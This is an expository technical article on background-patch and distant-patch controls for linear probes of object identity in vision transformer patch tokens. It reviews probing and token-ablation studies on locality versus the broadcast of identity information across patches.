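# Background-patch and distant-patch baselines for patch-level probes of object identity

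## Patch tokens, probes and the background-patch comparison

A background-patch baseline is a control for experiments that look for an object in a vision transformer's representation of an image. A vision transformer is a neural network that turns an image into a grid of vectors, one for each small square, or patch. Suppose a researcher trains a simple classifier to name the animal in a picture from a single vector that lies on a dog, and the classifier is usually right. The control repeats the measurement on vectors from the background, such as the grass or the sky. If accuracy is nearly as high there, the first result does not show that the network represents the dog where the dog is, because the classifier would have succeeded almost anywhere in the image.

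### From pixels to patch tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, which applied the transformer, an architecture built for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. The model flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to produce a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the "Base" size). It then adds a position embedding, a learned vector specific to that place in the grid. A patch token is the model's vector for one patch, at this point or at any later layer. The model also adds a CLS token to the sequence, which has no place in the image. In the original design, the final classifier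 takes only this token as input.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the Base size. Each layer contains self-attention, the only step that moves content between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. In self-attention, the model computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v from each token. For token i, it takes the dot product of qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every token j, divides by the square root of the dimension of these vectors, and turns the scores into positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The output for token i is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. The layer applies another linear map to this output and adds the result to token i's current vector. Several of these attention operations, called heads, run in parallel.

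Nothing in that sum depends on distance, so a token in the top left corner can take most of its new content from the bottom right, in the first layer as easily as in the last. Trained models do draw on distant patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head gathers content and found that some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of the image. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues found the same mix of short-range and long-range heads in the lowest layers and only long-range heads in the highest. In large models trained on ImageNet alone (about 1.3 million images, a small dataset for these models), even the lower layers had not learned to attend locally.

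So a token's position doesn't limit what the token can contain, but tokens still differ. Each layer adds to a token's earlier content instead of replacing it, so much of the original patch survives. Raghu and colleagues found that, in models trained to classify from the CLS token, final-layer tokens from the interior of the image were still most similar to their own patch of pixels. The match was much weaker in models trained to classify from the average of all patch tokens, so how local a token remains needs to be measured for each model.

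In convolutional networks, the older standard in computer vision, each unit instead depends only on a bounded region of the input, called its receptive field (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives the exact width of this field as one pixel plus a term for each layer, which is the kernel width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. Three layers with 3-pixel kernels and a stride of one give a receptive field 7 pixels wide. If a probe can still predict "dog" from such a unit fifty pixels away from the dog, the prediction cannot rest on the dog's own pixels.

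That guarantee weakens with depth. By the last layer, the receptive field measures 195 pixels in AlexNet, 212 in VGG-16, 483 in ResNet-50 and 1,027 in ResNet-101, so in the later networks it usually covers the whole image. Some locality remains, because pixels near the centre of the field have more influence than those at the edges. Luo and colleagues showed that this influence falls off roughly as a Gaussian, and that the region with appreciable influence grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the nominal field grows linearly. A vision transformer doesn't limit the receptive field at any depth.

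### Probes, masks and chance

The simple classifier in the opening example is a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They freeze a trained network, take the features h at one layer, and train only W and b in softmax(Wh + b) to predict a label. They compare probes to thermometers because probing leaves the network unchanged. A probe tests whether a given part of the model contains information about some factor in a form that a linear classifier can use.

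A network's layers cannot add information about the image that was not in the pixels, but they can rearrange what is there so that a linear classifier can separate the categories. In ResNet-50, for example, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes for the ImageNet category fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. So when a probe fails on a patch token, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form the probe cannot use.

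In a patch-level experiment, h is a single patch token, and the researcher needs an object mask to tell which tokens lie on the object. The mask is an annotation that marks every pixel belonging to the object. COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, has a mask for each labelled object. In *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) shrink the COCO mask to the size of the token grid and select the tokens it covers. These are object tokens, and tokens outside the mask are background tokens. A distant token is a background token at least a stated number of patches from the nearest object patch. Object accuracy is the share of held-out cases in which a probe correctly predicts the object's category from an object token. Background accuracy is the same measure for background tokens.

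Both numbers need to be compared with chance accuracy, which is what a classifier reaches when it ignores the token. With K equally common categories, chance is 1/K, so 50% for two and 5% for twenty. With unequal categories, it is the share of the most common category. If seven images in ten show a dog, a classifier that always answers "dog" scores 70%, so an accuracy of 72% from a patch of sky is only two points above chance.

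### What the probe has to predict

"Object identity" can stand for three different targets, and in a photograph with a single object they all come to the same label.

Some patch-level probes predict a single label for the whole image. Raghu and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each token position to predict the image's ImageNet category, using ten training images per category, and averaged the accuracy over positions. Patch tokens from models trained with average pooling did well in the higher layers, while those from the standard CLS model did poorly, probably because they had stayed local. The experiment uses no object mask, so the average includes both object and background tokens. It shows how far information about the category has spread over the grid, but doesn't show whether object tokens carry more of that information than background tokens.

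A stricter target is the category of one object among several. Khajuria and colleagues built two versions of this task. In the paired version, every image contains one of two "primary" categories, such as cat or dog, and one of four "secondary" ones, such as chair or couch. The probe has to name the primary or the secondary object from tokens on either. In the other version, the probe picks from twenty categories and has to name the object the token came from. Two tokens from the same image can then have different right answers, so a signal that is uniform across the image would not be enough. The twenty-way version complicates the background control, because a background token came from no object and so has no right answer. The paired version avoids this problem because the right answer, such as the animal in the image, is the same wherever the token lies.

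The weakest target is whether an object, such as a dog, appears anywhere in the image. Every token in the image then has the same correct label, so a probe can correctly detect the dog from a token on a cat. High accuracy on the dog's own tokens is therefore not evidence that the network ties the category to that location. Using a probe trained on presence to draw conclusions about location substitutes one target for another.

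### The comparison and what it licenses

The basic comparison is between object accuracy, background accuracy and chance for the same images, layer and target. In an invented example with twenty balanced categories, chance is 5% and the probe reaches 80% on object tokens. If it reaches 78% on background tokens, the signal is not local, and tokens picked at random without the mask would have given nearly the same accuracy. If it reaches only 6%, the probe depends on tokens from the object. If it reaches 45%, some of the signal is available everywhere and some only on the object, and the quantity of interest is the locality gap, which is the difference between the two accuracies.

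In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) explicitly compared object and background tokens, but for counting rather than object identity. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black shapes, from one to ten, on an otherwise empty image. From each image they took one object token, the CLS token and one background token "used as a baseline", and trained a linear probe on each type to predict the count. All the probes did badly in the early layers. In the final layers, probes on object tokens exceeded 90% accuracy, where chance is 10%. Probes on background tokens also predicted the count with high accuracy, so the object-token result alone does not show that the network stores the count specifically in the shapes' own tokens.

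This result is unusually easy to interpret because every background patch is blank and the shapes are placed at random, so neither the pixels of an empty patch nor its position reveals the count. The information must have come through attention. It is less clear how far this carries over to identity, because a count is a property of the whole image and Huang and Chang had trained the model to predict that count. A dog's identity is visible in the dog's own patches, and the network doesn't need to copy it elsewhere.

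### Where background accuracy comes from

With photographs, near-equal probe accuracy on object and background patches still shows that the signal is not local. It does not show why, because at least five factors can raise background accuracy above the chance level of 1/K.

Broadcast is the spread of information about the object, through attention, to tokens whose patches do not show it. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) offers some indirect evidence of this. In a Base-size model trained on ImageNet, the patch tokens that most resembled the CLS token lay mostly on background. Masking up to 70% of the input patches, starting with those tokens' patches, did not hurt the model's accuracy and in one case raised it by 1.2%. The paper attributes this to foreground information moving into the background tokens during training. However, resemblance to the CLS token is not a probe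 result, and the classifier might still have found cues in the background pixels even though it could do without them. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) describes a concentrated form of broadcast in some very large models, in which a few patch tokens with redundant local content store information about the whole image unless the designers add spare "register" tokens for that purpose.

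A probe can use scene cues in a background patch to predict an object even if no information has moved there from the object's patches. Cars are often found on tarmac and surfboards in surf, so a probe on a token that encodes only its own patch of road will beat chance on "car".

Some tokens labeled as background contain part of an object. Animal outlines do not follow a 16-pixel grid, so a patch that the shrunken mask leaves out may still contain an ear or a tail. Huang and Chang avoided this problem by aligning every shape with the grid, so that each patch was either fully black or empty. Objects in photographs cannot be aligned this way. Khajuria and colleagues also preferred pairs of objects that were likely to interact, and when a cat sits on a chair, many patches contain parts of both.

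Patch position can also leak the object's identity. Each token includes a position embedding from the start, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the learned embeddings reflect row and column. If elephants tend to fill the frame and birds do not, the background tokens in elephant pictures come mostly from the margins, and a probe can do better than chance from location alone.

Label frequencies are the easiest source to overlook. Unequal category frequencies raise the true floor above 1/K, as with the dogs above. In images with several objects, co-occurrence also matters. If cats in the data sit mostly on couches and dogs mostly on chairs, a probe that recognises a couch can often predict "cat" correctly. Khajuria and colleagues subsampled their images until all combinations of primary and secondary categories were equally common. Probes on one object's tokens still predicted the other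 object's category far above chance, so label frequencies cannot fully explain that result.

### A precedent in language models

Researchers studying language models ran into the same problem earlier. In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) trained classifiers on the vector of one word to recover facts about a different word in the same sentence. For example, they used the vector for "questioned" in "The lawyer questioned the judge" to predict whether the subject was singular or plural, or whether it was animate. They trained on 4,000 generated five-word sentences and tested on 1,000, using vectors from BERT and ELMo, which use context on both sides of a word, and GPT, which uses only the context before it. The classifiers were often nearly perfect. With GPT, they predicted the subject's animacy better from the vectors for the verb and the object than from the subject's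 own vector. The results largely held when Klafka and Ettinger added clauses and adjectives to put more distance between the words. The exact subject noun, out of thirty candidates, was harder to recover than these general features, but the classifiers still did far better than chance.

Two controls make these results convincing. GloVe vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, stayed at chance on every word but the target, so the neighbouring words did not reveal the answer by themselves. GPT stayed at chance on words before the target, as expected, because it cannot attend to later words. Neither control is available for photographs. Attention in a vision transformer runs in all directions, and nobody can balance how often grass appears with cows the way one can balance how often verbs appear with nouns. The closest equivalent to a GloVe vector is the patch token before the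 first layer, which holds only its own pixels and position. It is a weak substitute because later layers may make a scene cue linearly readable without adding any information from the object.

Researchers can interpret background accuracy in four ways. The first is that object identity is mainly encoded in the object's own patches, so a fair background baseline falls clearly below object accuracy. The second is that attention broadcasts identity to every patch, so high background accuracy is normal in a trained vision transformer. The third is that probes on background tokens mostly decode the scene and would stay accurate if the object were removed from the image. The fourth, sceptical view is that decoding accuracy from any patch cannot show where the network uses identity.

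## The view that object identity sits in the object's own patches

On the first view, a token on a dog mainly encodes that piece of dog. Attention adds context, but the category stays easiest to read from the dog's own tokens, so a probe should lose much of its accuracy when applied to tokens on the grass. Layers preserve a token's earlier content, which gives some reason to expect this. Image segmentation gives another. Khajuria and colleagues note that a single linear layer, applied to each final token of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, divides an image into labelled regions fairly well. This could not work if every token in an image got the same label. However, the linear layer only has to label a token's own patch, and the token can also encode the category of an object elsewhere.

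### Probes on photographs with two objects

The most thorough probing evidence comes from Khajuria and colleagues' paired task, in which each image contains a primary and a secondary object. They built six sets of COCO photographs, 16,288 images by their count. One set pairs cats and dogs with furniture, and another pairs a train or bus with a traffic light, bench, backpack or handbag. They excluded images that contained more than one primary category or more than one secondary category. They also preferred categories that resemble each other, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting a gross difference.

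The researchers took four kinds of vector from each image: the CLS token, the average of all tokens on an object, one random token on an object, and one random token from the whole grid. They trained a separate linear probe for each kind of vector at each layer, using 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Chance accuracy is 50% for the primary object, 25% for the secondary object and 12.5% for the combination of the two. They repeated this for nine image encoders, eight of them vision transformers.

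In BLIP, an encoder trained for image captioning, the averaged object tokens and the CLS token gave almost the same accuracy for the primary object (0.92 and 0.91). For the secondary object, accuracy was 0.81 from its own tokens and 0.66 from the CLS token. In CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, a single token on the secondary object gave 0.76, the average gave 0.77, and the CLS token gave 0.65, so averaging does not explain the advantage. The secondary object's own tokens preserve information about it that the CLS token partly loses.

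This comparison doesn't involve the background, though. A poor result from the CLS token shows that this token lacks the information, but the patches of carpet around the chair might still have it. The closest thing to a background baseline in this experiment is the token drawn at random from the whole grid. As the locality view predicts, it did clearly worse than object tokens in the last layer of BLIP, the larger version of BLIP, and FLAVA, another model trained on images and text.

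The main counterexample, from the same experiment, is a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21k images. Probing a single token on the primary object gave 0.88, as did probing the CLS token, while probing a random token, chosen without the mask, gave 0.84. Khajuria and colleagues suggest that the training objective is responsible. A classifier needs one label per image, while captioning and text matching require a model to keep several objects apart. If they are right, only some training objectives produce locality, and results from BLIP do not carry over to an ImageNet classifier.

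They also compared two versions of CLIP, one built on a transformer and one on a convolutional network. In the last layer, a random transformer token gave 0.84 for the primary object and 0.54 for the secondary object, while a random unit in the convolutional network gave 0.72 and 0.45. They attribute the difference to attention. The convolutional figures are still far above chance, possibly because late convolutional units have wide receptive fields.

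The random token may land on the object, so it is not a clean background baseline. Suppose the object covers a fraction f of the grid, and write O for object accuracy and B for background accuracy. If one probe handles both kinds of token as well as two specialised probes would, the random token's accuracy is R = fO + (1 − f)B. The published difference is then O − R = (1 − f)(O − B), which is smaller than the true locality gap O − B. The four-point difference in the ImageNet model corresponds to a gap of 5.7 points if the object fills 30% of the image, and eight points if it fills half. Correcting for this would strengthen the evidence for the locality view, but not enough to support the view for this model, because background accuracy would still be around 0.8 where chance is 0.5.

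### Measures of binding and entanglement

Khajuria and colleagues summarise the paired task with two numbers. Write A with two subscripts, the first for the object that the tokens come from and the second for the object that the probe has to name. A_sp, for example, is the accuracy with which the secondary object's tokens reveal the primary object. The measures are

M₁ = A_ss

M₂ = A_sp / A_pp

M₁ is the probe's accuracy at identifying the secondary object from that object's own tokens. The paper treats it as a measure of binding, meaning that a few tokens represent the object well. M₂ measures entanglement by comparing how well the primary object can be identified from the secondary object's tokens and from the primary object's own tokens. If an object's identity sits in its own patches, M₁ should be high and M₂ low.

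The measures also predict performance on a separate test. Khajuria and colleagues trained twenty-way probes on 40,000 COCO images, tested them on 5,000, and split the test objects by whether the image's human-written captions mentioned them. Across the nine encoders, M₁ correlated at 0.94 with accuracy on the unmentioned objects. M₂ correlated at 0.74 with the drop in accuracy from mentioned to unmentioned objects, so encoders with more entangled tokens tended to lose more accuracy on the unmentioned ones. Nine encoders is a small sample, and several belong to the same families.

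A defect that matters more for the locality question is that M₂ never gets near zero, because the primary task has two categories and a token that contains nothing about the primary object still scores 0.5. Its floor also depends on the denominator, A_pp. With no leakage at all, an encoder with A_pp = 0.95 would have an M₂ of 0.53, and one with A_pp = 0.75 would have an M₂ of 0.67. The second encoder would look more entangled only because it is worse at recognising the primary object. Subtracting chance from both accuracies before dividing would remove this artefact. M₁ is an object accuracy with nothing to compare it to, so an encoder that encoded "chair" in every token in the image would get an excellent M₁.

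Both measures also depend on the layer. In the larger BLIP model, accuracy for secondary objects fell from 0.87 at layer 20 to 0.73 at layer 23. Testing only the final layer can therefore miss object information that was present three layers earlier.

### Removing the object's tokens

Other evidence comes from experiments that don't use probes. In a vision-language model, a vision transformer encodes an image, a small adapter network converts the patch tokens into inputs for a language model, and the language model answers questions about the image. Researchers can replace some of these tokens before they reach the language model and check whether it still names the object. The replacement happens after the vision transformer has run, so attention has already had many layers in which to copy the object's identity to the background. If the background tokens hold a copy that the language model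 can use, it should still name the object when the object's own tokens are replaced.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, established the design that later studies adopted. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5, which passes 576 patch tokens to its language model, and chose COCO images with a small object covering 12.6 tokens on average. To remove a token's content, they replaced it with the average token over a large set of ImageNet images, so that the language model still received a familiar kind of input. They counted how many previously correct answers became wrong.

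Replacing the object's tokens spoiled 33% of the answers when the model had to describe the image, 15% when it had to say whether the object was there, and 33% when it had to answer a specific question such as what is on the bed. Also replacing the ring of adjacent tokens, for an average of 33.4 tokens in all, raised these figures to 72%, 51% and 87%. Replacing 40 random tokens spoiled 2%, 0% and 0%.

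The LLaVA-1.5 figures for the description and yes/no tests probably come from about forty images. The filtered dataset contains 4,318, but every percentage for these tests is a multiple of 1/39 or 1/41. The results for a related model, LLaVA-Phi, do not have this pattern, and they show an even larger gap between replacing object tokens and replacing random ones. Replacing the object and its ring eliminated between 83% and 96% of the answers, while replacing 40 random tokens eliminated at most 9%.

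In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) repeated the test on 2,248 objects in 1,720 COCO images, with two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL-3.5. They asked each model to list all the objects in the image and counted an answer as correct if it included the target. They also ran the experiment on Pascal VOC, another set of annotated photographs. The table gives the percentage of targets named.

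| Dataset and model | All tokens intact | Object tokens replaced | Random tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 58.1 | 19.4 | 56.6 |
| COCO, LLaVA-1.5 13B | 65.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |
| COCO, InternVL-3.5 8B | 83.3 | 33.2 | 83.0 |
| Pascal VOC, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 73.4 | 31.4 | 73.0 |
| Pascal VOC, LLaVA-1.5 13B | 83.0 | 54.8 | 84.5 |
| Pascal VOC, InternVL-3.5 8B | 97.1 | 52.9 | 97.3 |

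For LLaVA on COCO, both interventions replaced 8% of the tokens. InternVL receives each COCO image at two resolutions. The object accounted for 13% of the tokens in one view and 10% in the other, and the random control in the table replaced 16%.

The random control needs to replace at least as many tokens as the object intervention, because replacement does some damage wherever it happens. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues also asked the models to draw a box around the target, replacing a random 48% of the tokens lowered the smaller LLaVA's success from 35% to 26%. If a study replaced a large object's tokens but only a handful of random ones, the object's greater effect might come from the amount of image removed. An equal count rules that out. The random control alone is not evidence against broadcast, because removing scattered tokens would do little harm whether the identity lay only in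 the object's tokens or every token had a copy. The large drop when the object's tokens are replaced is the evidence against a usable copy in every token.

The table also shows that the models kept between a third and a half of their correct answers on COCO after losing every object token. On Pascal VOC, two of the three models kept more than half. Some of these answers may be guesses from context, although Schaumlöffel and colleagues tried to exclude such cases. They painted over each object with plausible background and kept only images where the model recognised the object in the original but not in the altered version.

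The tokens just outside the object account for part of the accuracy that remains after the object's own tokens are replaced. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues extended the replaced region by one ring of tokens, accuracy on COCO fell further, from 19.4% to 11.3% in the smaller LLaVA and from 33.2% to 23.7% in InternVL. A second ring made little difference. The object tokens already included every token whose patch overlapped the mask by even a single pixel, so the first ring should contain almost none of the object. Either identity information had spread a short distance, or the immediate surroundings helped the model to recognise what was left. On this evidence, "the object's own patches" has to include a narrow margin around the object.

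They also shuffled all the image tokens before the language model received them. Success at drawing boxes fell from 35% to 2% in the smaller LLaVA, but object naming did not suffer in the LLaVA models and fell by only two points in InternVL. Naming therefore depends on the content of the object's tokens and hardly at all on their position in the sequence.

The effect extends to video. In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested versions of two model families on questions about short clips, and scored each model relative to its performance with all tokens intact. In the video-trained LLaVA-NeXT, replacing an average of 354 tokens inside the target's bounding box left 17% of open-ended answers correct, while replacing 900 random tokens left 89%. On the same test, the contrast was much weaker in the video-trained LLaVA-OneVision, at 61% against 90%.

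Random tokens are an imperfect match for an object's tokens because they are scattered, while an object's tokens form a compact block. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison, using 614 staged photographs that each contain a target object and a reference object. In Qwen2.5-VL, replacing the target's tokens reduced success at drawing a box around the target from 85% to 20% and left success for the reference unchanged at 86–87%. Replacing the reference's tokens reduced success for the reference from 87% to 26% and left success for the target unchanged. The effect therefore depends on which object's tokens are replaced, not just on replacing a compact block.

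The same experiment also shows a limit of the locality view. Liu and colleagues asked the models how the two objects were arranged, for example whether one was to the left of the other. Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly 96.1% of the time with all tokens intact and 94.8% without the target's tokens, so some information about an object remains almost fully available after its tokens are removed. The smaller LLaVA's accuracy was equally stable, but it was only 25%, which is chance on a question with four options. Neither of the experiment's tasks measures category, so the evidence for and against the locality view bears only indirectly on identity.

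These ablation studies probably make identity look more local than a probe would, for two reasons. First, all four kept only images on which the model failed once the researchers hid or painted over the object. This filter makes sense for studying where information from the object's pixels ends up, but it removes the images in which context would have been enough, so the drops would be smaller in an unselected sample. Second, ablation detects only information that the language model uses. If the carpet tokens contained a readable trace of the cat that the language model didn't use, a trained probe would find it but ablation would not.

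### When the probe chooses where to look

These experiments use masks to fix in advance which tokens count as the object. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, let the probe select its tokens. They generated images with 18 coloured shapes each, drawn from eight colours and eight shapes, and asked which of the 64 colour-shape combinations were present. Naming the colours and shapes in an image is not enough to answer this, because an image with a red square and a blue circle may or may not also contain a red circle.

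For each combination k, such as "red square", the attention probe learns a query vector q_k and takes its dot product with every final-layer patch token sᵢ of DINOv2-Large. It averages the tokens, weighted by a softmax over these dot products, and passes the result to a quadratic classifier, which predicts whether the combination is present. Always answering "absent" is right 71.9% of the time. The attention probe removed 96.8% of this baseline's errors, for an accuracy of about 99%. The best probe on the CLS token, a four-layer neural network, removed 64.4%, for about 90%.

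When the combination was present, the largest weight almost always fell on the matching object's patch. The probe was not given the object's location, so this is good evidence that the object's own token was the most useful one for the task. It is weaker evidence that other tokens lacked the information, because training favours the best source and a probe of this kind can put little weight on a second source that is nearly as good. Huang and colleagues also describe the pattern from inspection and give no rate for it. Their images contain separate, non-overlapping shapes, with no scenery that could have drawn weight away from the object.

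Some researchers apply the model's own output layer to individual patch tokens instead of training a probe, but the results are a poor guide to locality. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) used the output layer to score each token for the image's correct category, then compared the mean scores on the object and the background. In a standard Base-size classifier, the object scored higher in 98.4% of images, which looks like strong support for the locality view. In CLIP-L/14, however, the object scored higher in only 4.3%, and a few ordinary classifiers had the same inverted pattern.

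LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP-L/14 as its image encoder, and there it was removing the object's tokens that hurt performance. The higher background scores in CLIP therefore cannot mean that identity is in the background. In most of these models, training fits the output layer to the CLS token alone, and nothing forces patch tokens to use the same directions for the same categories. Schaffer and colleagues prove for a small one-layer transformer that different weights can implement the same optimal classifier and still produce opposite maps. By the same reasoning, the 98.4% supports locality less than it appears to.

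When researchers translate patch tokens into words with a language model's output layer, failing to find object names at background tokens is also weak evidence about what those tokens contain, because the method fails on most object tokens too. Neo and colleagues found that, at the best layer, an average of 23.7% of a large object's tokens gave the correct word in LLaVA-1.5, and only 6.5% did in Qwen2-VL. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports from inspection that object names rarely appear at background tokens, but only 2% of all 173,173 image tokens in that analysis had the name of any object in the image as their top word.

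### Other objects in the object's tokens

To fit these results, the locality view must allow for a good deal of mixing of identity information between objects' patches. Khajuria and colleagues report that, in the paired task, probes on the secondary object's tokens identified the primary object with an accuracy of 0.89 (chance is 0.50). For example, a probe on a couch token could usually tell whether the image contained a cat or a dog. Probes on the primary object's tokens identified the secondary object with an accuracy of 0.65 (chance is 0.25). In BLIP, a probe on the secondary object's averaged tokens identified both objects correctly 65% of the time, about five times the chance rate.

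Distance may explain part of this. The paired objects often share patches, so cross-object accuracy does not measure how much a distant token would reveal. Results from the convolutional version of CLIP also support a simple explanation of this kind. Probes identified the secondary object from convolutional units on the primary object almost as well as from the transformer's tokens (0.59 against 0.60), although they did considerably worse with random convolutional units.

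Leakage also varies with how prominent the object is. A probe can identify the main subject of a photograph from tokens on other things nearly as well as from the subject's own tokens, but identifying a secondary object depends more on that object's own patches. The locality gap therefore tends to be larger for secondary objects, such as handbags and traffic lights, than for the main subjects that most probing experiments use, such as a dog in the middle of the frame.

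## The view that identity is broadcast to every patch

On the second view, attention copies the identity of the main subject, such as a cat, to the patches showing the couch, the carpet and the wall, and by the later layers a probe can read it almost anywhere. Decoding "cat" from a couch token is therefore expected, and a large locality gap would need a special explanation.

### How training could spread a label

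A classifier's training data gives one label per image and no information about where the labelled object is. How hard this pushes each token towards the label depends on how the model turns its tokens into a prediction. With average pooling, the model takes the mean h̄ of its N final patch tokens and computes the category scores as z = Wh̄ + b. If p holds the predicted probabilities, and y holds a 1 for the correct category and a 0 for every other, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to token i is

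∂L/∂hᵢ = Wᵀ(p − y) / N

The right-hand side is the same for every i, so in a photograph of an airliner, training pushes a sky token towards "airliner" just as strongly as it pushes a wing token. The sky's pixels may not identify the airliner, but attention can transfer that information from the wing token to the sky token.

In a model that classifies from the CLS token, this gradient is zero for the final patch tokens because the classifier does not use them. Patch tokens in earlier layers still matter, since the CLS token collects information from them, but each can contribute different evidence and none needs to encode the object's full identity. Any broadcast in the last layer must therefore be a side effect. This is plausible because the CLS token and the patch tokens pass through the same query, key and value matrices, so a layer that has learned to gather global information for the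 CLS token may also gather it for the patches.

### Conflicting results from the last layer

Raghu and colleagues compared the two designs in ViT-B/32, a Base-size model with 32-pixel patches. The two versions performed about equally well when they probed each one on the representation it had learned to classify from, either the CLS token or the average of the patch tokens. When they probed individual patch tokens, only the pooled model did well.

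One of the probes trained by Raghu and colleagues comes close to a distant-token baseline, although they used no masks and did not present it as one. In the pooled model, they trained a probe on only the first token, which corresponds to the top left corner of the image. It did very badly in the early layers, but in the last layer it almost matched a probe trained on the average of all tokens. Photographers rarely put their subject in the corner, so most of these first tokens must have been background. Raghu and colleagues concluded that the tokens were largely interchangeable in the later layers of this model.

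A year later, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) reported in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* that the tokens of a CLS model were nearly interchangeable too. They used ViT-B/16, which has 16-pixel patches and classified 84.20% of ImageNet's validation images correctly from its CLS token. They applied the trained classification layer, unchanged, to one final patch token at a time. Accuracy averaged 75.75% over the patch positions and reached 80.16% at the best one, compared with 0.1% by chance.

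This experiment also has no masks, but its average accuracy is too high for the background tokens to have been uninformative. If object tokens did as well as the CLS token, the earlier formula for a token drawn at random from the grid, R = fO + (1 − f)B, would give a background accuracy of about 72% for objects covering 30% of the image and 67% for objects covering half. This is consistent with Khajuria and colleagues' ImageNet-21k classifier, where a random token came within four points of an object token.

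Ghiasi and colleagues say that identity information spreads to every patch in the last layer. In a second experiment, they kept the CLS token out of the first eleven layers and inserted it in the twelfth, with the same starting value for every image. The model still classified 78.61% of images correctly, so the patch tokens entering the last layer together already held most of the necessary evidence, and one round of attention was enough to collect it.

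They also checked whether the earlier tokens were still local. For each feature (one number in the model's internal vectors), they found the images that activated it most and blacked out every patch where it was inactive. They then blacked out a growing share of the active patches. In every layer but the last, the remaining activation fell in proportion to the number of patches removed, as expected if each patch's activation depended on its own pixels. But a probe combines hundreds of features and could detect a global signal too faint to show in any one of them, so background accuracy at layer eleven might still be high.

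Ghiasi and colleagues say their result contradicts that of Raghu and colleagues, who found that patch tokens in CLS models stay local through the last layer. Both groups examined the last layer, so the choice of layer can't explain the disagreement. The models differ in patch size and training. Raghu and colleagues' main models were trained on JFT-300M, which is much larger than ImageNet and has different labels, while Ghiasi and colleagues' model had a classification layer for ImageNet.

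The read-out probably matters more. Raghu and colleagues fitted their probes to ten images per category, while Ghiasi and colleagues reused the model's own classifier, which was trained on the CLS token. A final patch token may be the sum of a category signal, which it shares with the CLS token, and a larger signal that describes the patch. If so, a probe fitted to so few images would separate the two signals poorly, because ten pictures of airliners show different things in any given patch. A classifier that already used the directions of the category signal could succeed on the same token. Running ten-shot probes on Ghiasi and colleagues' model would test this, but neither paper includes that comparison.

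Schaffer and colleagues' warning about reading patch tokens with a model's output layer applies mainly when that layer fails to identify the category. When it picks the right category out of a thousand three times in four, the tokens must contain information about the category. This is strong evidence that single patch tokens in the last layer of this one model predict the image's label.

### A few tokens that summarise the image

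Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found a much less even broadcast. They were studying why DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots on empty background. In the largest version, with 40 layers, they measured the norm (the length) of each final patch token. Most norms lay between 0 and 100, with a small separate group far above. They set a cutoff of 150 by hand and called tokens above it high-norm. These made up 2.37% of tokens, or about six in a 16 by 16 grid. The right cutoff varies from model to model.

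High-norm tokens tend to appear on patches that look almost the same as their four neighbours, such as plain sky. They are more common near image borders, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens are high-norm. They began to stand out around layer 15 and appeared only after the first third of training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them.

Darcet and colleagues tested what these tokens contain by training logistic regression classifiers to predict an image's label from a single token, picked at random from either the image's high-norm tokens or its ordinary ones. They trained a separate classifier for each kind of token and repeated this on fourteen datasets. The table gives the percentage correct for eight of the datasets.

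| Dataset | CLS token | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft models) | 87.3 | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Cars (car models) | 91.5 | 10.8 | 85.2 |
| CUB (bird species) | 91.3 | 18.6 | 84.9 |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 96.9 | 47.8 | 94.1 |
| SUN (scenes) | 78.6 | 37.7 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad categories) | 99.4 | 97.1 | 99.3 |
| ImageNet | 86.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
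| Places205 (scenes) | 66.4 | 53.1 | 55.1 |

The aircraft result is the best evidence in this literature that information moves between patches. A patch of plain sky contains nothing that distinguishes one aircraft model from another, yet a probe identified the model 79.1% of the time from high-norm tokens, which mostly lie on patches like that. Attention must have brought the information there. The transfer also seems to displace what the token held before. A linear probe identified a token's position in the grid 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens, with an average error of 0.79, but only 22.8% of the time for high-norm tokens, with an average error of 5.09. Pixel reconstruction was also worse from high-norm tokens.

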